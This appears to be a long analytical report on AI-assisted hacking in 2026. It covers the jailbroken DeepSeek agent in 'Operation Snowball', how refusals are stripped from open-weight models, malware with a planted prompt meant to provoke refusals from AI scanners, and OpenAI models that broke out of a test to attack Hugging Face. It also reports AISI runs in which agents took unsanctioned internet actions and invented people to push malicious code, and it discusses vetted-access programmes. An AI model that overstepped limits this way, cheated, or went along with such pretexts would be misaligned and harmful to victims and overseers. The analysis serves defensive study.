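The government had made no second order of this kind public by July 2026, but a later one might be hard to spot. The June order became public because it removed a model that people were already using. A company that received a similar letter before a launch could quietly comply and postpone the release.

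The government may be able to control the release of new models without issuing another order. An official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, and a person familiar with the matter called the arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. This requirement did not ban foreign users, but OpenAI would have had good reason to cooperate after seeing Anthropic lose its best model overnight.

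McCann reports that the National Security Agency, the Treasury and CISA had until 1 August to deliver a classified benchmark. The benchmark could make future decisions more consistent, but if it stays classified, outsiders still won't know how much a bypass must add to an attacker's abilities before the government acts.

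## Operation Snowball and models whose weights are public

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because it controlled access to the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. In November 2026, Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, reported an attack in which a jailbroken DeepSeek model did most of the hacking.

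### What the agent did

An AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider, which Malbear has not named, and 13 organisations that use the provider's data centre and cloud services. Malbear calls the attack Operation Snowball and discovered it because the operator had left a working directory open to the internet. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that the directory held more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports. The agent ran on a custom framework and a model called DeepSeek Flash.

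The operator wrote little, and in Chinese. Some messages were only "Go on" or "Stop". In others, the operator set the range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits, or asked about the agent's list of weaknesses. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said the operator mostly checked on progress and set the next objective, according to the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV. GTG-1002's operators had approved each attack and chosen what to steal, so Snowball's operator seems to have left more to the model. However, somebody also had to build the framework and write its standing instructions, and the short messages don't reflect that work.

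The agent got in through a flaw in BroadWorks, Cisco's software for running telephone services. Cisco had fixed the flaw in August. The agent then used flaws first catalogued in 2013 and 2020 to take over a machine connected to several internal networks and to gain a second foothold. Security software stopped it at least twice. After one block it changed its approach, and after another it wrote a replacement for the tool it had lost, both times without instructions from the operator.

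The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private cryptographic keys, and a healthcare organisation's directory data. The agent also reported reaching subscribers' billing records, about 80 backups from systems that monitor the provider's business customers, and millions of patient records in a database that still had its default password. These claims are less certain. Știrile ProTV says that the agent compromised all 13 organisations and extracted thousands of billing records. But Mascellino points out that Malbear does not say whether all 13 were breached, how much data left the network, or whether any victim confirmed the agent's claims. Mascellino's account is safer to rely on, especially since Claude invented some of its results for GTG-1002.

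Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* reports that no third party has checked the scale of the theft. It also reports that CISA added the Cisco flaw to its list of flaws under active attack on 10 November. That may be partial corroboration, though CISA could have been acting on Malbear's report, published two days earlier.

Malbear thinks the activity fits an operator of Chinese origin but does not link it to a state. Either a spy or a criminal hoping to sell the data might want a telecoms company's records.

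### Did the attack need the jailbreak?

Pham found no refusals in any of the sessions. This shows that the jailbreak worked throughout, but not that DeepSeek Flash would have refused without it. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, says in The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks* that DeepSeek has "very low cyber guardrails". If he is right, the model might have accepted some of the requests without the jailbreak, and the operator may have used it as a precaution. Malbear could test this by giving the model the same requests without the jailbreak.

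Pham thinks the agent did more in two weeks than the operator could have done without a team. That is plausible, since the agent could work around the clock. But a single competent intruder could probably have broken in without the agent, given an unpatched system and a default password. The model may have affected how far the intrusion spread more than whether it happened.

### Where the model ran

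The published accounts do not establish whether the model ran on the operator's own machines or through a hosted service. Știrile ProTV reports that Pham found a version of DeepSeek Flash on the server, which suggests a private copy. But a journalist might also describe the server that way if it held only the agent's software and transcripts and sent requests to a model elsewhere. The jailbreak doesn't settle the question either, because a downloaded model keeps its safety training until somebody removes it.

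The answer matters because it decides which safeguards were absent:

| Where the model runs | Safety training | Classifiers | Monitoring and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own machines | Present until removed | None, unless the operator adds them | None |
| DeepSeek's own service | Present | Only if DeepSeek uses them | DeepSeek can do both |
| Another company's hosting service | Present, unless someone has altered the model | Only if the host uses them | The host can do both, but DeepSeek can't |

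If the operator had a private copy of the model, no company had a chance to notice the attack. If the operator used a hosted service, the company running it had more than two weeks to notice the attack and apparently didn't stop it, a failure that better monitoring could fix. Malbear can probably tell which happened, because an agent framework's settings normally include the address of the model it uses.

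### What publishing the weights changes

A model gets most of its knowledge of computers from its main training. Safety training comes later and mostly affects which requests the model will answer. Someone with the weights can therefore train the model a little further on examples in which it complies, until it rarely refuses. This takes far less data and computing power than the main training because the model already has the skills. They can also find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and change the weights to suppress it, which requires no further training.

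Once one person removes a model's refusals and publishes the altered version, everyone else can download it. Jailbreaks spread in the same way. Știrile ProTV reports that the one used in Snowball was among those shared on public code platforms, so the operator may have needed little skill to get past DeepSeek's safety training.

The usual remedies depend on control that a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI could strengthen GPT-5.6's safeguards for all its users as soon as it learned of a jailbreak. DeepSeek can make its next model harder to jailbreak, but it can't change a copy on somebody's computer. A private copy also lets an attacker test thousands of jailbreaks without risking an account, whereas repeated failures on a commercial service may trigger a review.

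Outsiders then have to rely on attackers' mistakes to learn about such misuse. Earlier in 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had similar luck when it found a Chinese-speaking operator using DeepSeek to find and attack targets autonomously. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the operator's own AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation. Anthropic can find a careful attacker by studying its users' requests, but a careful attacker with a private model leaves traces only in victims' networks, and those traces may not show that a model was involved. The known cases are therefore probably a small sample of unusually careless attackers.

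### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best commercial models on cyber tasks. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, those two models can handle tasks only about 35 to 55% as long as the best models can. AISI's later results suggest that models may be improving faster than that, which would make the difference larger.

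The July estimate also predates GPT-6 Astra, which beat AISI's hardest simulated network. The gap may have widened since then, unless newer open models have improved as much.

Hackers also don't always use the best open model. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a more powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and thinks it costs hackers too much to run, according to The Business Times. Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's control over it, but users still have to pay for the computers to run it. The practical gap may therefore be wider than AISI's figure for a small group, although a government could afford the computers.

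The two DeepSeek cases show how much the result depends on the target. The operator Unit 42 described let the agent choose a flaw and search the internet for systems that had it. In one session, the agent identified 84 exposed servers, found only one that looked vulnerable, and failed to break in. Help Net Security reports that none of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded. The operator also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three. Unit 42 nevertheless thought the agent had done hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes.

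Snowball's agent succeeded where this one failed, perhaps because it had a better model or framework. It also had two weeks to work on a single large network with old software inside. A model several months behind the best was good enough for that network, but that is little evidence of how it would do against a well-maintained one.

### Distillation and how it spreads capability

Open models may get some of their ability from the closed models they compete with. In distillation, a developer gives a large set of questions to a strong "teacher" model, records the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student can gain abilities this way for far less than the teacher's developer spent to achieve them. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without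 permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, notes that OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek earlier that month. In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers. The figures cover different periods, so the last column below gives a rough daily average.

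| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect them. Much of the traffic came through resellers that use false identities and stolen keys. Several of the companies also tried to obtain Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic hides partly because it is useful for training.

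Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to the student. This is true of classifiers and account monitoring, which are not part of the model. Refusals could transfer if the training examples included them, but a company copying Claude's coding ability has little reason to keep examples in which Claude declined to help. Whether the student refuses to help hackers then depends on the safety training its developer adds. If the developer publishes the weights, users can undo that training.

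Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about the subject, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has not said how large this effect is, but AISI's view that hacking skill is a by-product of gains in reasoning and coding makes the claim plausible.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu directly pursued hacking ability before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers converted public data on software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Zhipu had turned to these two models after giving up on Fable.

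### The Chinese replies

The Chinese government gave the fullest reply. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu. China's commerce ministry answered the next day that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported the ministry's rejection alongside Anthropic's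 accusations, although the ministry had spoken before Anthropic published them.

The accused companies have said less. After Anthropic made an earlier accusation against Alibaba in June, the company did not answer the state-run Global Times before publication. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. Speaking before Anthropic accused SenseTime itself, he described the accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" that Chinese companies were climbing.

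Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and Anthropic doesn't dispute this. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts, the stolen payment details and the breach of its terms, which the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address. However, a breach of Anthropic's terms does not by itself show that a company broke the law.

Anthropic is in a good position to count the exchanges, since they passed through its systems. Connecting the accounts to particular companies is harder. Anthropic says it did so with high confidence, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The American agencies' advisory supports the general accusation, though some of their information may have come from the AI companies. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses, and in February it used distillation as an argument for the chip export controls it had long supported. Large-scale copying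 probably took place. Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models has much weaker support, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying improved the Chinese models.

The September report also makes cases like Snowball harder to interpret. Anthropic says that DeepSeek selected customers who were using certain coding tools, secretly passed their requests to Claude, and returned Claude's answers as its own. A hacker who used DeepSeek's hosted service through one of those tools might therefore have been getting help from Claude, subject to Claude's safeguards. There is no sign that this happened in Snowball, where the operator used a custom framework.

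### Why states still use closed models

A government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, remove the model's refusals, and keep its targets secret from every AI company. GTG-1002 nevertheless used Claude, by deceiving it, and so left a record of its operation on an American company's systems. GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 also used Claude in 2026, although GTG-10007 has no proven link to a state.

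TeamT5's evidence suggests that many Chinese state groups have chosen DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Li told The Business Times that it was "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers". TeamT5 says it has obtained scripts and logs that show groups affiliated with the government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group used it to write exploits, and another to map a company's internet domains. A third used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 also says that such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. The increase is consistent with AI adding to their labour, but the groups may also have hired people or received new orders in the same period.

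Li says that hackers choose DeepSeek partly because it is relatively powerful, but that Western models are "highly sought after" and their safeguards take much more effort to get around. If so, the safeguards on American models push some state hackers towards weaker models. How much this protects victims depends on how much weaker those models are and how difficult the target is to hack.

Some groups still think the extra effort is worthwhile. In September 2025, when GTG-1002 was active, open models were further behind than they are now, and few could have run a long operation reliably. A commercial service also requires no expensive hardware, and a tool like Claude Code comes ready to use. An operator with a list of targets and a deadline may also just use the tool that works best, even if the intelligence service would prefer a private model.

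A group that buys a hacking tool built with a closed model benefits from the model without having to get around its safeguards. The Business Times reports that a small Chinese company used ChatGPT to help build a program for decrypting a stolen database of Signal messages. The company sold hacking tools to at least four groups, and activity linked to one of them overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department describes as state-backed. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* lists ChatGPT and Claude Code alongside DeepSeek among the tools used by groups linked to the Chinese government.

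Attackers can also use both kinds of model in one operation. Deepwatch, a security company, describes Chinese operators who had a DeepSeek model analyse targets, plan ways past defences and rewrite failed exploits. They then used Claude Code to carry out the work, after telling it that it was an authorised tester. Deepwatch is summarising other researchers' findings, so the details may be unreliable. But the method makes sense for an attacker who wants Claude's skill as an agent and expects it to refuse the most suspicious requests. Claude would receive less of the plan, so the operators would have less to explain with a pretext. Anthropic could still notice the commands that Claude ran, whereas no one could have noticed the commands if the operators had used DeepSeek for everything.

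## Safeguards that hinder defenders, and access for vetted users

Classifiers on commercial models can block defenders' work, while attackers can avoid them by running an open-weight model privately. In the summer of 2026 a Russia-aligned group wrote malware meant to make AI tools refuse to analyse it, and commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack on its own systems. Developers mostly respond to such problems with vetted access, giving looser safeguards or stronger models to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

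### Malware designed to trigger a refusal

Security teams often give suspicious files to a language model, which can explain what the code does much faster than a person can. In August 2026 the Slovak security company ESET described on its site, WeLiveSecurity, a script that the group UAC-0099 had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment, a line that the computer ignores when it runs the script, asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET thinks the group wanted a model analyzing the file to refuse the supposed request and stop before it reached the harmful part.

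Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports that UAC-0099 has previously broken into organisations and handed suitable targets to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. If the planted prompt works, state-aligned hackers benefit from a safeguard without getting round it. But ESET does not say that the prompt fooled any scanner, so the case shows only that the group thought it worth trying.

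The trick depends on a badly designed scanner. Clearly separating the file from the user's instructions should make the model less likely to treat the comment as a request. A refusal also helps the attacker only if the scanner takes it as a sign that the file is safe. If the scanner sends refused files to a human analyst, the comment draws attention to the malware. ESET recommends further checks whenever a model gives no answer, and says no single model should decide whether code is safe.

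Others tried this before UAC-0099. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) described in June spyware that began with text about nuclear and biological weapons. WeLiveSecurity also lists tricks that don't rely on refusals, such as telling the model to report a malicious file as clean or padding the file until it no longer fits in the model's context window. Removing a model's safeguards would therefore solve only part of the problem.

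### Refusals during the attack on Hugging Face

Safeguards hindered Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, when it investigated a breach of its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that AI agents had broken into part of those systems and reached some internal data and credentials. The company's security team wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on the company's own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

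Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable but gives no source.

The attacker had fewer restrictions than the defenders. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from one of its own model evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of their test environment to look for the answers to a hacking challenge. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do.

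Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Delangue's business is built around open models, so he has an interest in the argument. David Sacks, who had defended the government's order against Fable 5 a month earlier, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Anthropic had made much the same argument against that order.

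Hugging Face itself was more cautious, and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive material in the logs from leaving the company, which would be a reason to use an open-weight model even if commercial models never refused.

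The refusals seem to have delayed Hugging Face, though the company doesn't say by how much. A company without the hardware or staff to run a large model would have been delayed longer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were also facing high refusal rates across the leading models, but it gives no figures.

### Anthropic's programmes

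Vetted access lets the developer decide beforehand whether a user is likely to be defending a system or attacking one. The developer then has to judge people as well as requests, which can lead to different kinds of mistakes.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). The aim, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), was to give defenders of important software time to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar models. The project began with about 50 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The organisations added in June included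 some in power, water and health care.

Anthropic also runs the Cyber Verification Program, which anyone doing security work can apply to join. It originally offered a single level of looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. The table shows the rules as of early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

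| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main checks | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, description of the work, basic account security | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests, developing exploits | Organisations | The same, plus evidence of genuine testing work, staff background checks and tighter security | 75 |
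| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government, evidence of authority to test such systems | 25 |

Access has widened quickly. In April only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model, but by December an independent researcher could apply for access with a photo ID and a paid account. That researcher gets only the defensive tier and can't use Mythos to attack a system, even with the owner's permission. According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, Glasswing members will move to Specialized Access for newer models.

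Some of the checks are stronger than others. Anthropic verifies identities and asks Red Team applicants for evidence such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report, but applicants only have to attest that they carry out background checks and control their devices. Anthropic's systems enforce some rules directly. In the programme's developer interface, for example, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access until it removes the extra users.

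Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted requests refused. It also normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Someone who wants to keep an attack log private, as Hugging Face did, would need an exemption or another model.

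The programme would probably not defeat UAC-0099's trick, which used a comment about nuclear weapons. Other safeguards cover that subject, and the programme loosens only the cyber safeguards.

Defense Access should help a company in Hugging Face's position, because it explicitly covers responding to attacks. But the company would need to join before an attack, since Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in two days and Hugging Face needed its analysis in hours. Hugging Face does not say whether it had applied to any vetted-access programme before the attack.

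### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, and its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme is now part of it. Since August the scheme has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that repairs are effective. Daybreak Red adds authorised attack tests and exploit development. The programme's help page, which OpenAI updated in November, sets out which safeguards apply to each model:

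| Access | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with a paid account. They must prove their identity and use a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. Only organisations can apply for Red. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company, Persona, first verifies the organisation, and OpenAI then reviews whether it is suitable. Red customers must also manage their staff's logins centrally.

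Even after approval, the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. This is sensible because employees in departments such as marketing don't need a model that writes exploits.

Blue customers may be missing less than the table suggests. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access performed best on ExploitBench under the standard limit on how long the model could work. If Blue customers can get such results from a general model, the tiers differ more in which requests the model refuses than in its skill, and the checks for Blue have to keep out capable attackers as well as novices.

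GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, shows what defenders stand to gain. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, which is roughly $1,300 per flaw. These are OpenAI's own results, and a customer with less computing power and expertise might do worse. At the end of November, customers still needed separate approval to use the model, though OpenAI had promised to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

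### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs partly by rating how dangerous the model would be without them. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of capability in areas such as cybersecurity, and each level requires specific protections. OpenAI assigns a level after testing the model and consulting experts. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

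Applying the requirement during development makes sense because a capable model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to speed up work on monitoring and containment.

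OpenAI slowed the release of Astra before confirming that the model was Critical, a rating that covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that rating. On 1 September, after more tests, Astra became the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

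Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public. This was consistent with the rating, which describes the model's ability, because the decision to release it also depends on how well the safeguards restrict that ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened Astra's protections because of the rating. OpenAI also kept the strongest cyber features from most users. By November only Daybreak Red customers could use Astra with fewer refusals, while Blue customers had the same safeguards as everyone else.

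The specialised models show how the rating affects access. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and released it to a selected few. On the same day, it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated one level lower at High, to all Red customers.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that, under the strengthened protections, Astra may misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and stop, even during tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action. When a program is using Astra through the API, the task stops, which could waste hours of an agent's work.

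OpenAI wrote the scale, rated the model and judged the safeguards sufficient. Outside evidence supports the rating better than the judgment about safeguards. AISI's December tests are consistent with a high capability rating, but OpenAI's account of its jailbreak testing does not mention AISI checking Astra's safeguards.

### Small and foreign defenders

Vetted access favours organisations that can document what they do. A large bank can send Anthropic a security certificate and the cybersecurity section of its annual report. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a publicly credited discovery needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A person who tests systems alone would not meet the two-tester requirement, and neither company lets individuals apply for its attack-testing tiers.

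Foreign defenders face further obstacles. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These precautions are reasonable against the groups described in earlier sections, but they make access harder for an honest company in a country with intrusive laws. The US government takes part in reviewing every Specialized Access application, including any from a European grid operator that wants its own team to use that tier. However, SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access to Mythos Preview.

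The companies' best reply is that most small organisations don't need direct access to the models. A local hospital is unlikely to employ exploit writers, but it may buy security software or hire a firm to protect its network. Anthropic is building Mythos 5 into such products, which give customers a finished result, such as a repair, but don't let them instruct the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar programme for security companies. This is a good compromise for routine defence because it makes misuse by customers difficult. It would be less useful in an unusual attack, where investigators need to ask questions that the product's designers did not expect.

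This route was still expanding at the end of 2026. In October, Anthropic accepted applications only from firms whose own staff use Claude on customers' behalf. By December, it also accepted defensive products that don't give customers direct control of the model, but not products that let customers instruct it freely.

Both companies also subsidise defenders. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits. The credits help defenders who can't afford a strong model, but not those who fail the vetting.

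The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. Defenders can use the same open-weight models, as Hugging Face did, which weakens the complaint. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open model, was competitive on structured security tasks with commercial models released about two months earlier. It was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the work for which defenders most want a stronger model. Vetting therefore hurts excluded defenders most when commercial models are far ahead of open ones, which is also when it denies attackers the most.

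### Stolen and dishonest accounts

Criminals have already tried and failed to use stolen credentials to access an unreleased Claude model, and an account with looser safeguards is an obvious target too.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made vetted users' accounts harder to steal. In December, Anthropic still let Defense customers use API keys that expire within seven days, but it had set 15 December as the date to end this. Its two higher tiers already require API keys to be switched off. OpenAI normally accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses that the customer has registered.

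Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks, which a seven-day expiry would have cut by at least two thirds. But attackers with AI agents can do a lot of damage in a day or two, so replacing the keys altogether is a real improvement over expiry.

Vetting does not stop an approved user who is dishonest. Some of the evidence that Anthropic accepts from testing firms, such as public credit for discovering a flaw, shows skill more than good intentions. Background checks may help, but the employer carries them out. The developer therefore also has to monitor approved users, which is harder than monitoring ordinary accounts because an attacker using a Red Team account can look just like a tester doing the job. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know which systems the customer had permission to attack. Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that someone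 authorises each test in advance, but its published rules don't require them to submit each authorisation.

Each additional user may find flaws that would otherwise go unfixed, but also gives thieves another account to steal. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic limits its most sensitive groups to 75 and 25 users per organisation, but has published no limit on the number of organisations.

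### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which security firms can use the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access may be able to find flaws that its competitors can't. Both companies make money from the customers they approve and sell their own security products, so they might be tempted to favour good customers or keep out rivals.

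Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to justify a refusal to an outside body. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI says that a purchase does not guarantee access, which is some reassurance that large customers cannot simply buy it, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applies that rule consistently.

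If safeguards are to differ between users, somebody has to make these decisions, and Anthropic's published criteria are much better than the lobbying that preceded them. Anthropic also relies partly on outside judgments, since it accepts established accreditations for testing firms. A government could make all of these decisions instead, but the order against Fable 5 came without published reasons, which suggests that government decisions would not necessarily be more open. An independent appeal for rejected applicants would answer much of the objection without requiring the companies to give everyone access. Defenders can also apply to both companies, so a mistake by one need not exclude them from both.

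### When the model exceeds its instructions

Vetting checks the user, but an agent can also do things its user never asked for. Classifiers may block some of those actions. When a developer switches off the classifiers for a trusted customer, the main remaining protections are the model's training and any limits the customer places on it.

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks with internet access, having deliberately disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three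 days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, going out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from one connected line of activity. Axios reports that in separate AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, compared with 7.8% for the older Mythos Preview. These results are a poor basis for deciding which company's models behave better.

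The set-up encouraged some of the behaviour. In several runs, AISI had accidentally given the agent reason to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to finish the task without doing so. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

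In another incident OpenAI describes, the model probably did misunderstand. The testing firm Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real website. A configuration error then connected the test to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Better training in following instruction might not have prevented this, because the model had been told it had no internet access.

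AISI's tests don't show how often a vetted customer's agent would act outside its permitted limits. Ordinary users can't get the configurations AISI used, and approved customers' models still have some safeguards. But a Red Team customer's agent, like those AISI tested, has hacking tools and a difficult goal, and refuses less often. Axios describes an accident at Xbow, whose agents test clients' systems with permission. Xbow forgot to switch on its own restrictions during a laboratory test, and its agent stole credentials and used them to explore the target's internal messaging system and cloud accounts.

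A customer can reduce the risk by limiting which systems an agent can connect to. AISI is adding such limits to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized customers to attest that they restrict outgoing connections. OpenAI's published requirement for GPT-6 Cyber restricts where a customer's requests come from, which helps against stolen keys but does not stop an agent from attacking the wrong system.

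OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. According to The Vanguard USA, the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI says its internal tests show an improvement. However, a model trained on a simulation of one incident may still fail in a different one. A better test would put the model on an unfamiliar network with a tempting route outside its permitted targets, and have an outside group count how often it took that route.
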